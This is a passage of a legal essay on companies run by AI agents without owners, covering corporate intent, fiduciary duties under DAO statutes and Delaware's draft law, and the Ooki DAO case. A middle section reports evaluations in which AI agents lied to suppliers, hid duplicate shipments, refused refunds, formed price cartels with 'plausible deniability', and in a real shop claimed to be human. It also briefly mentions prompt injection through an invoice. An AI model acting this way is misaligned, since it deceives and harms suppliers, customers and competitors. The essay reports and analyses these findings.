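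Selection may explain some of this, since a founder is more likely to endow a foundation with a healthy company than a failing one. Foundation ownership also does not prevent wrongdoing. A charitable foundation holds most of the shares in the German engineering company Robert Bosch, although a separate trust holds most of the votes. In 2015 Bosch agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of car parts and to pay a $57.8 million fine.

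These organisations suggest that a company without owners can behave about as well as its competitors, and sometimes better. But all of them have human boards. Hansmann and Thomsen found in 2013 that Danish foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's managers, which suggests that outside review of management helps. An ownerless company run by an AI agent would have neither a board nor an outside reviewer unless its founder provided for them.

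### Corporate guilt when no human intended anything

Many crimes require intent, and courts usually find a company's intent in one of its people. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to treat an employee's acts and purposes as the railway's own. Federal courts now generally ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English judges traditionally looked for someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind".

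Suppose the vending agent emails a competitor's agent and the two agree never to sell water for less than $2. Price-fixing is a crime under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that prosecutors must prove intent. If no human at either company knew about the emails, there is no employee whose intent a court can attribute to the company. A civil case would be easier because the effect on competition can be enough without proof of intent.

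Scholars have proposed several ways round this. Mihailis Diamantis argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that courts should treat a company's algorithms as part of its mind, much as some philosophers treat a person's notebook as part of her mind. Elise Bant looks for a company's intentions in its systems, policies and practices, so a prosecutor could rely on how the business operates without finding a guilty individual. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose applying objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of looking for a mental state in the software. The people and companies behind the AI would be responsible for meeting those standards.

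Some statutes already describe harm in a way that avoids the problem. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI models refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if ... committed by a human". Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies uses presumptions about what an AI knew and intended. Kolt argues more generally that an agent's behaviour either complies with the law or breaks it, whatever the agent's legal status.

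Bant's approach seems to fit an AI agent best, because the agent's instructions, notes and emails can show what it was trying to do in more detail than most human managers write down. Ayres and Balkin's approach works well when a business deploys an agent, but an ownerless company may have nobody behind it except a founder who left years ago. Even if a prosecutor wins, the court can only fine the company or help the state close it.

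### How AI agents run a simulated business

The best evidence on how such a manager might behave comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money. The model searches for suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go bankrupt. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

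The agent is told in its instructions that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance and that the company it works for will give it no help. An agent whose founder has left would be in a similar position. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports each model's average results over six solo runs and describes how the models behaved. Anthropic makes Claude Opus, OpenAI makes GPT and xAI makes Grok.

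| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
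| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had sought from its current supplier and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes, which is the kind of evidence Bant's approach would use.

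Collusion has appeared repeatedly in these simulations. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes a summer 2026 game in which three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

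Some models carried on after identifying the legal problem. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 describing price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the model considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. It would not commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that what the model refuses to do depends more on how easily an act can be detected than on how much damage it does, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

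Opus 5 also identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act but later proposed similar arrangements, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Across six Arena games, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The agents could report problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

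A real company that did these things would often be breaking the law. Price-fixing is a crime, and a supplier who relied on an invented quote might have a claim for fraud. Refusing a refund may be lawful, depending on what was wrong with the product. The agents had an ordinary, lawful goal, selling snacks at a profit, but chose unlawful or legally doubtful ways of reaching it.

Models could succeed without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any model in the table without lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) did find that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. It joined fewer cartels, and the testers found no deception. But Fable 5, released soon afterwards, behaved worse and lost to Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

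Conduct also varies between versions of a model, and a newer version can behave worse. Andon Labs had cited OpenAI's earlier models as an example of high scores without misconduct, but GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers. An ownerless company meant to run for decades will have to replace its model at some point, and there may be nobody to check whether the new one behaves like the old one.

### How far to trust the simulations

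The instructions push the models hard towards profit. According to *Andon Labs*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's safety report for its Mythos Preview model, the model's Arena instructions included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. A business that gave its agent clear limits might see quite different behaviour. TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a plain instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst conduct in every model.

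The models may also know that the customers are simulated. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said Fable considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because a simulated customer couldn't be harmed. If that was the reason, the model might treat real customers better.

Suspicion can also make a model perform worse. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the published paper on the test and suspected that its suppliers were fake. The model placed small orders, bargained weakly and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. It came twelfth, with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon made $16,484. Andon Labs thought caution explained only part of the poor result.

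The figures show that several leading models will lie or collude for profit without anyone asking them to, at least when they have a single target and no supervision. They don't measure how often an agent would cheat a real supplier.

### What happened in real shops

AI models running real businesses have mostly made blunders. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a partnership with Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions said that it was the "owner" of a vending machine, that it should generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money. Staff talked it into steep discounts, and it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

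Anthropic published a second report in December 2025, after giving the shop newer models and better tools. The shop's finances improved, but the agent still came close to breaking laws it had apparently overlooked. It was ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 statute bans trading in onion futures. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. An agent can make such mistakes without being ruthless if it has the power to make offers and judges poorly when to check the rules.

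Andon Labs has run machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) listed seven, with more than $14,000 in total sales and over 500 users. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one machine into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-size shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Observer reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees, and that the premises cost $7,500 a month. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* says the goal was to turn a profit. Luna predicted that the shop would do so within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

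They were right to doubt it. The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for busy weekends. In September, Slashdot summarised a visit by the local news site SFGATE, which found the shop without customers and losing money fast.

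Luna's mistakes also affected people outside the company. bzh.life reports that it didn't always tell job applicants they were talking to an AI. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A human manager might have done the same, but Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

Humans limited the damage throughout. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff, and when Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. Humans probably also limit the damage to some extent at the Stockholm café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that an agent called Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations there. Andon Labs signed that lease, so the landlord can pursue a conventional company. None of these businesses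 tested what an agent does when it has no owner to correct it or pay its bills.

### Whether bad goals, ruthlessness or incompetence is the likeliest cause of harm

Incompetence has been the most common problem in real shops run by AI, and so far it has mainly lost money for the companies that ran the experiments. In another business, it could hurt customers badly. An AI manager that forgets its own lateness policy might also forget a safety warning about a batch of sandwiches. An incompetent company tends to run out of money, which limits how long it can cause harm but also leaves nothing to compensate its victims.

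A deliberately harmful goal could do the most damage, but it needs a founder who wants that damage and an agent that will cooperate. None of these experiments gave a model such a goal. Fable 5's refusal to commit insurance fraud suggests that some models would turn down some requests, though a founder could try other models until one agreed.

An agent could pursue a lawful goal ruthlessly even if its founder meant no harm, because an honest founder would probably tell it to "make a profit". This becomes a greater concern as agents get better at business. The best Vending-Bench 2 score roughly doubled between February and November 2026, and some of the higher-scoring models were still lying to suppliers. Such ruthlessness is the most likely source of serious harm from a capable agent running an ordinary company. GPT-6 Astra's record suggests that a founder could avoid it by choosing the right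 model and setting clear limits, but if she then leaves, she has to get both right the first time.

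## Who owes fiduciary duties, to whom, and who can enforce them

A founder who walks away from an AI-run company can't correct its agent later, so it matters whether anyone else is obliged to. In an ordinary company, that obligation comes partly from the directors' fiduciary duties. When code or an AI agent manages the organisation, it is often unclear who owes those duties, and sometimes nobody does.

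A DAO can involve two kinds of fiduciary duty, and either can exist without the other, but people often confuse them. First, the people who run an organisation may owe duties to it and to its members. For example, if one developer holds the only password for updating the cyclists' smart contract, she may have to use it for their benefit. Second, an organisation can itself owe duties when it takes charge of someone else's affairs. If a running club asked the cyclists' DAO to look after its $20,000, the club would expect the DAO to put the club's interests before its own.

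English courts treat someone as a fiduciary if she has undertaken to act for another person in circumstances that create a relationship of trust and confidence. In *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023), a case about bitcoin developers, the Court of Appeal stressed that this test is objective, so it depends on the responsibility a person took on, whatever she privately intended.

### When the organisation itself is the fiduciary

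A fiduciary doesn't have to be human. Banks have acted as trustees for well over a century. If the cyclists' DAO has a legal wrapper, the wrapper can agree to look after the running club's money and owe the club a fiduciary duty. (Without a wrapper there may be no entity to owe it, and the club would have to find individual cyclists who had taken on the job.)

Some fiduciary rules would apply to a software-run company without much trouble, because they don't depend on anyone's state of mind. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), the House of Lords made a trust's solicitor give up the profit on shares he had bought using information he got while acting for the trust, even though he had acted honestly and the trust had made money too. So if an AI agent put the club's $20,000 into a venture that paid the wrapper a commission, the club could claim the commission without a court having to decide what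 the agent intended. A court can also make a corporate trustee repay a loss, or appoint a new trustee in its place.

The club would no longer have a human to sue if the company ran out of money. In *In re USACafes* (1991), a corporation managed a partnership, and investors alleged that the corporation's directors had taken side payments in return for selling the partnership's business too cheaply. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the directors themselves owed the partnership a duty not to use their control of its property to enrich themselves at its expense. That gives the people who control a corporate fiduciary a personal reason to make sure it fulfils its duties, but if only software controls the company, there is nobody to hold liable under the rule.

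Regulators would catch some of these cases. US states generally require a licence to offer trustee services to the public, and an applicant with no human managers would be unlikely to get one. But nobody checks the less formal roles, such as holding money for a running club.

### What the DAO statutes provide

Under section 17-31-110 of the Wyoming Statutes, *Standards of conduct for members*, no member of a DAO registered as an LLC has "any fiduciary duty to the organization or any member" unless the DAO's articles or operating agreement provide otherwise.

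This would matter less in an ordinary LLC, because the members could appoint managers, who owe duties by default. But Wyoming's DAO statute has no manager-managed option (*With New DAO Law on the Books, Utah Joins Race*, The National Law Review, 2023). The members run the organisation together with its smart contracts. (The original act also let a smart contract manage a DAO alone, but legislators removed that option in 2022 and required that at least one human keep control.) So unless the founders add a duty, nobody in a Wyoming DAO may owe one, even though a human must control it.

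The Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021), the bill that introduced the state's DAO statute, requires founders to include, in the articles or the operating agreement, a conspicuous notice that the DAO's code and documents may "define, reduce or eliminate fiduciary duties". Someone who buys tokens on an exchange may never open the document containing this notice.

Wyoming also offers a decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association for DAOs that don't distribute profits. Its rule is slightly narrower, because under section 17-32-117 of the Wyoming Statutes, *Duties of members*, a member owes no fiduciary duty "solely by reason of being a member". A member who also took charge of the association's money might owe one because of that job.

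Both Wyoming laws keep the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a rule of contract law that stops one party from defeating the bargain by exploiting something the contract doesn't cover. Suppose a cyclist with 60 percent of the tokens votes to pay her own firm $40,000 for repair stands worth $8,000. A duty of loyalty would make her justify the price. The other cyclists, relying only on the covenant, would have to persuade a court that everyone would have ruled out such a deal if they had considered it at the start. They might well succeed, unless the agreement plainly let a majority spend the fund however it liked, because the covenant doesn't override the agreement's terms.

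Charlton, Adams and Whang (2023), in *The Decentralised Autonomous Organization*, argue that the freedom to opt out gives a misleading impression of legal oversight. They want minimum obligations for managers that founders can't remove, mainly to stop insiders from misappropriating members' contributions. This is sensible, particularly as many token holders are strangers who never negotiated anything, but these obligations would do little for people outside the DAO.

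Utah's rule covers more people. Under section 48-5-307 of the Utah Code's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act*, a court may not infer that a DAO's developers, members, participants or legal representative owe fiduciary duties "towards each other or third parties solely on account of their role". They owe these duties if they explicitly hold themselves out as fiduciaries or accept the status in the by-laws. This nearly reverses the English approach, in which a court looks at what someone undertook to do and ignores the label she chose.

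Perhaps by accident, Utah's list leaves out administrators, whom a DAO may appoint to take particular decisions, and doesn't mention duties to the DAO itself. Utah's ordinary LLC law, followed by general principles of law and equity, applies to matters that the act and the by-laws don't cover. A court could therefore decide that an administrator who took the DAO's money had breached a duty to it. But a Utah DAO doesn't need an administrator. If it has none, the members hold the administrator's powers as a class, and the act protects members.

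According to The National Law Review's *Utah Passes Innovative DAO Legislation*, Utah's DAO act follows a version of the COALA model law, which a group of blockchain lawyers drafted. Protecting developers makes sense, because someone who fixes a bug in her spare time shouldn't have to answer to thousands of strangers for their savings. The act still leaves members liable for their own torts, and anyone who deploys the code in bad faith or with gross negligence may be liable for a "failure event". This means an error or exploit that disables the DAO or fundamentally changes how people expected it to work, so it wouldn't cover harm from code that did exactly what its designer intended.

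The Virginia General Assembly's *Limited Liability Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act* (2025), a bill that legislative staff drafted in November 2025, comes closest to putting a duty on an identifiable person. It would require each DAO's bylaws to name an "operator of record" with fiduciary duties to the organisation. The draft is unfinished, and the citation to the law that defines those duties is still blank. The operator may be "a person or entity", so it could be an LLC run by an AI agent. The draft would also require a warning, much like Wyoming's, that the DAO's documents and code may eliminate fiduciary duties. If that extends to the operator's duties, a founder could appoint an operator and waive its duties in the same document.

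### Delaware's freedom to remove duties

Founders don't need a DAO statute to get rid of fiduciary duties. If a Delaware LLC's agreement doesn't address them, courts impose corporate law's duties of loyalty and care on the managers, as Weil's *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in an LLC Operating Agreement* explains. But section 18-1101(c) of the state's LLC Act (reproduced by FindLaw) lets the agreement expand, restrict or eliminate those duties. Under section 18-1101(e) (quoted by Morris James, a Delaware law firm), the agreement can instead keep the duties but remove liability for breaking them. It can't remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, or liability for violating that covenant in bad faith.

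Delaware judges enforce these waivers. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware LLC Parties Cannot Bypass Fiduciary Waivers via Implied Covenant* (2026) discusses a recent example, *Khan v. Warburg Pincus*. The court confirmed that people who have agreed to waive fiduciary duties can't use the implied covenant to bring them back, even, in some cases, when a deal gives minority investors different terms from the majority. The founders of a Delaware corporation, by contrast, can't remove the duties by contract.

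The usual defence of waivers is that business partners know what they want. An investment fund that owns shares in two rival firms may refuse to join a third if loyalty to it would mean selling the others, and its partners can demand a better price for agreeing to a waiver. This defence doesn't apply to an ownerless company, because the founder writes the agreement alone and then leaves, without bargaining with anyone. Her waiver would usually make little difference, though, because the default duties fall on managers, and an AI agent that is not a legal person can't owe them.

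### Who enforces duties when nobody owns the organisation

Somebody must also be able to sue over a breach of duty. In a Delaware LLC, only members and people to whom they have assigned their financial interest can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. In *CML V v. Bax* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a lender bring one against the managers of an insolvent LLC, although creditors of an insolvent corporation may do so. If the forty customers won $2 million and the memberless vending company couldn't pay, they couldn't bring a derivative suit either. A bankruptcy trustee could take over the company's claims, but would need to find a human manager or adviser worth suing.

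Other organisations have long existed without owners, and the law has usually given someone else the power to enforce the duties owed to them. For a charity, that is the attorney general, because charities often serve the public at large. New York's attorney general lost her bid to dissolve the National Rifle Association but continued her claims against its executives. In 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had led the association for three decades, had breached his duties, and ordered him to pay it about $4.35 million. This solution doesn't extend to every ownerless company, since a vending business isn't a charity merely because nobody takes the profits.

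A purpose trust holds property for an aim instead of for particular people. English judges traditionally refused to uphold such trusts unless they were charitable, largely because nobody could ask a court to enforce them. Guernsey, where some DAOs set up their wrappers, solves this by requiring an enforcer, separate from the trustee, who must see that the trustee carries out the purpose. In the many US states that have adopted the Uniform Trust Code, a court can appoint someone to enforce the trust if the founder didn't.

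The Cayman Islands created the foundation company in 2017. Unlike a Cayman LLC, it can continue to exist after its last member leaves, provided it has at least one supervisor. A supervisor can attend and vote at general meetings without being a member, and holds the directors to account in the members' place.

The founder chooses the enforcer or supervisor, so she can appoint a friend who never reads the accounts. She may also be able to appoint a company, and if the AI agent that runs the foundation also controls that company, the agent will be supervising itself. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the enforcer or supervisor to be an independent human.

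A more basic limit is that an enforcer has to uphold the purpose the founder wrote down. If that purpose is to make a fund as large as possible, the enforcer should object when the trustee isn't making enough money.

### Whether the developers are fiduciaries

If a DAO or its software has no manager, whoever can change the code may have the most power over it. Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, asked the English courts to treat such people as fiduciaries. It claimed to own bitcoin worth about $4 billion in April 2021, and to have lost the private keys in a hack. Without the keys it couldn't move the coins. It sued the developers of four bitcoin networks, arguing that they had a duty to write a software patch that would give it back control of the coins.

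The High Court threw the case out in 2022. Mrs Justice Falk didn't think bitcoin owners could realistically be said to entrust their property to a shifting and unidentified group of programmers. She also thought that a patch for Tulip's sole benefit might be disloyal to the other owners, because they had joined a system in which only a private key can move coins.

The Court of Appeal reversed her decision in February 2023. Lord Justice Birss compared the developers, as Tulip described them, with a bank's programmers, who answer to its board. On Tulip's account, the bitcoin developers answered to nobody and alone held the passwords to the code, so they made decisions for every owner, and the owners had to rely on them.

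He thought the developers arguably must not add a feature that benefits them and weakens the owners' security, and he found it hard to see what such a duty could be if not fiduciary. They arguably also had to deal with bugs that people reported, because nobody else could install a fix. He considered it at least realistic to argue that they had to help an owner recover coins once a court had decided who owned them. Helping one owner would not necessarily be disloyal to the rest, since trustees often have to make decisions that favour one beneficiary over another.

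The developers disputed nearly all the facts. They described themselves as part of a large, changing group with no organisation. They argued that if they released Tulip's patch, the miners (who run the computers that validate transactions) would refuse to install it, or the network would split in two. Birss cited legal scholars on both sides. Angela Walch calls decentralised governance a myth and argues that developers are fiduciaries, while Haque and colleagues argue the opposite. He concluded that only a trial could settle how much control the developers had.

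That trial never happened. In a separate case in 2024, the High Court found that Wright had lied about having invented bitcoin, and Tulip dropped its claim that April, according to Freshfields' *Self proclaimed creator of bitcoin found to have lied*. Only a dispute over costs remained, as a later High Court judgment published by The National Archives shows. The Court of Appeal had decided only that Tulip's case was arguable, so its decision can't be cited as a ruling that developers are fiduciaries.

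Even so, Birss's reasoning is useful for thinking about DAOs. The claim looks strongest where a small, known team has sole control over updates, as in many DAOs, and weakest where token holders really do decide and anyone can copy the code and leave. The Barrister Group's *The Tulip Trading case and the future of liability in Web3* similarly notes that the judges treated decentralisation as a question of fact instead of assuming it. Utah's statute would block the argument for DAOs registered there, at least where the argument rests only on the developer's role.

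The same reasoning could apply to a developer who kept the power to update the vending agent after the founder left. She would control how the company's money was spent, and might owe the company a duty not to program the agent to buy from her brother. But it is hard to see how she would owe a fiduciary duty to the forty customers, who bought sandwiches and didn't entrust any property to her. The Court of Appeal set aside the argument that an imbalance of power is enough by itself to make somebody a fiduciary.

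### Whether software can be a fiduciary

Like a human fiduciary, an AI agent can hold the passwords to somebody's money, decide how to invest it and promise to put the owner's interests first. But only a legal person can owe a legal duty, and software is not one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program behaves disloyally, the court will look for a breach by the person or company using it.

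A legislature could change this by declaring that an AI agent owes fiduciary duties. The agent would still have no money of its own to pay damages, and an owner who notices a problem can already replace it. The declaration might be more useful against third parties, because Delaware courts can hold someone liable for knowingly helping a fiduciary to breach its duty. If a supplier hid instructions in an invoice that tricked the vending agent into overpaying, the company could then sue the supplier for its part in the agent's disloyalty, though it could probably sue for fraud anyway.

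Loyalty would also be hard to define for software that exists in many copies. A human who negotiated for both the vending company and its sandwich supplier would need informed consent from both. If two copies of one model represented the two companies, they might bargain as hard as strangers would, or they might reach an understanding that suited neither company. A court would have to decide whether to treat them as one negotiator or two.

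### The duty clauses in Delaware's draft law

Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies puts fiduciary duties on the owner. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) provides in section 81-405 that the single member "owes the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care". This is more than Delaware requires of most owners. A parent company can normally run a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary for its own benefit, because nobody else has a stake in the subsidiary's profits.

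The people most likely to benefit are the company's creditors, including anybody it has injured. Suppose a catering firm owns the vending company and makes it overpay by $100,000 for the firm's sandwiches. The firm has breached its duty of loyalty, and the company has $100,000 less for the forty customers. The company has a good claim to recover the money. But under section 81-702, "only the member" may bring a case in the company's name, and the member is the catering firm, which would be the defendant.

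Creditors have some other ways to reach the money. If the overpayments leave the company with less capital than the draft requires, a creditor can enforce the member's obligation to make up the shortfall. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company for cause, and the court may appoint a receiver to wind it up. It is unclear from the draft whether the receiver could sue the catering firm. A dissolved company may bring lawsuits, but section 81-702 has no exception for receivers. A judge would probably try to find one, since a receiver who couldn't sue the person who emptied the company would be of little use.

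Selling the company wouldn't obviously help either. A new member could sue in the company's name, but under section 81-502 the buyer "becomes liable for all obligations" of the seller, so a buyer who sued over the overpriced sandwiches might have taken on the debt itself.

The member may also be able to narrow the duty. Its operating agreement governs "the rights and duties of the member", and the draft's list of what an agreement can't change does not include section 81-405. The agreement can't excuse bad faith, intentional misconduct or wilful violations of law. But a sole owner could probably use it to remove its own liability for carelessness, with no other party to object.

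The duty does have one practical effect even if the member never sues. The company must ordinarily reimburse its member for costs and liabilities that arise from being the member, but not if they arise from a breach of section 81-405. A disloyal owner therefore can't make the company pay her legal bills, which leaves more money for the people the company has harmed. If she narrows the duty in the operating agreement, she also narrows this exception.

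The draft imposes no duty of loyalty or care on the AI manager. Section 81-301 calls it "an agent of the AIC" and requires it to manage the company "in compliance with the operating agreement and this chapter". A lawyer could argue that the manager still owes loyalty, because agents do under general law and the draft keeps general principles of law and equity where they are consistent with it. But the draft expressly imposes fiduciary duties on the member and none on the manager, so the better reading seems to be that the manager owes none. An owner who wants a loyal manager can write that duty into the operating agreement, though only she and the company could enforce it.

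The draft also does not guarantee that a human owes the duty. The member can be a Delaware LLC, which might itself be run by software. The LLC can name a human representative, but the draft gives that representative no fiduciary duties. If any people controlled the LLC, a court could apply the *USACafes* rule to them.

### Why injured neighbours cannot use fiduciary law

Suppose an organisation's code has one instruction, to grow its treasury (the money and other assets it holds). It rents a warehouse beside a row of houses and fills it with computers that mine bitcoin. The treasury gains $30,000 a month, but the computers' fans roar all night and the neighbours can't sleep. Soundproofing would cost $200,000 and earn nothing.

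| Type of organisation | Who owes fiduciary duties, and to whom | Who can sue over a breach | Why the neighbours can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Directors, to the corporation and its stockholders | The corporation; a stockholder on its behalf; creditors on its behalf if it is insolvent | They hold no shares, and the noise costs the corporation nothing |
| Delaware LLC with members | Managers, to the company and its members, unless the agreement removes the duties | The company; a member or assignee on its behalf | They are outside the agreement |
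| Memberless LLC run by software | Nobody, unless a human still controls the software | Possibly a receiver or bankruptcy trustee | There is no fiduciary, and no member to persuade |
| Wyoming DAO LLC | Nobody by default; members owe one another good faith under their contract | The DAO or a member, for breach of contract | They are not parties to the contract |
| Wyoming nonprofit association | Nobody merely as a member; good faith still applies | The association or a member | They are not members |
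| Utah DAO | Only people who have accepted or claimed fiduciary status | Whoever they agreed to serve | Developers and members owe outsiders nothing by virtue of their role |
| Virginia DAO (draft) | The operator of record, to the organisation | The organisation; the draft names nobody else | The operator serves the organisation |
| US charity | Directors or trustees, to the charity and its purposes | The charity; the attorney general | The attorney general protects the charity's purposes, and growing a treasury is not a charitable one |
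| Guernsey purpose trust | The trustee, to carry out the purpose | The enforcer | The purpose is growth, which the noise serves |
| Cayman foundation company | Directors, to the company | The company, under its supervisor's eye | The supervisor stands in for members, not for outsiders |
| Delaware AIC (draft) | The member, to the company; the AI manager owes none expressly | Only the member, in the company's name | They can't use the company's name, and a profitable warehouse harms no one the duty protects |

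In most of these organisations, a manager could leave the fans running and disturb the neighbours without breaching a fiduciary duty. Directors of an ordinary corporation wouldn't have to pay for soundproofing, but the business judgment rule would protect them if they did so because they thought it good for the company's reputation. If the noise broke a local ordinance, directors who knowingly allowed it would be disloyal, but the claim would belong to the company rather than the neighbours.

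The neighbours would do better to complain to the city or sue for nuisance, a tort that doesn't require anyone to owe them a duty of loyalty.

Some lawmakers have tried to widen what directors must consider. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' profits against the interests of people whom the business materially affects, which would include the neighbours. But under the statute the directors owe those people no duty, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors balance these interests. Similarly, directors under English company law must have regard to the company's effect on the community, but they owe that duty to the company.

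This makes sense because a fiduciary who had to be loyal both to the company and to people with a claim against it would face a conflict in almost every decision, and could defend nearly any choice by pointing to the side it had helped. That reason is much weaker when the company has no owner, because no investor's interests compete with the neighbours'. Letting the neighbours sue a named human directly would then be easier to justify, as the forty customers might sue the vending company's figurehead.

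## Whom courts have held responsible for DAOs

A right to sue a human would help the neighbours only if someone could identify a human to sue. Some founders have chosen a DAO hoping that nobody could. Regulators and customers have tested whether this works in American courts since 2022. Judges have usually found that people behind the code could be held responsible, but most of these rulings came early in a case or after the DAO failed to defend itself.

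### How a regulator sued Ooki DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a company called bZeroX, whose software let people bet borrowed money on the prices of digital currencies. In August 2021 they handed control of the software to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki DAO. The business and the fees stayed the same, but token holders now voted on how to use the administrator keys, which could update the code, suspend trading or move customers' funds.

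The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. It alleged that the founders had made the transfer because they thought a DAO would be beyond the reach of regulators. To start the case, the CFTC had to deliver the court papers to the DAO, which had no address or officers. It put them in the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this in a short order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2022).

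Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, asked Judge Orrick to reconsider. Some argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one was like trying to hold the internet liable. Orrick disagreed in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), because in his view the CFTC was suing the people who used the keys. California law recognises an unincorporated association where two or more persons join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, and act under a common name in circumstances where fairness requires a court to treat them as an entity. Orrick reasoned that the token holders' common purpose was to govern the DAO, and that fairness required treating them as an entity because the software was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible".

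Orrick thought that even token holders who never voted seemed to belong to the association, because the point of holding a token was to be able to vote. Nobody had suggested another reason to him, though many people buy such tokens only because they hope the price will rise.

The judge had little doubt that the DAO knew about the lawsuit, because its members had discussed it in the forum and held a straw poll on how to respond. As a precaution, he also ordered the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

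Nobody appeared for the DAO, and in June 2023 Orrick gave judgment against it by default. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) explains that the Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which the act defines to include associations. Orrick fined the DAO $643,542, or $214,514 each for offering these trades outside a registered exchange, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to check its customers' identities. He also banned it from continuing and ordered the removal of its website. According to the CFTC (2023), the order to take down the site binds even the companies that host it or register its domain name.

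When a defendant doesn't appear, a judge takes the claimant's properly stated allegations as true. Orrick therefore never tested the CFTC's evidence, and he declined to adopt its proposed findings of fact. His legal reasoning deserves more weight, because the four outside groups had argued against it at length, but he is a single trial judge, and another court could disagree.

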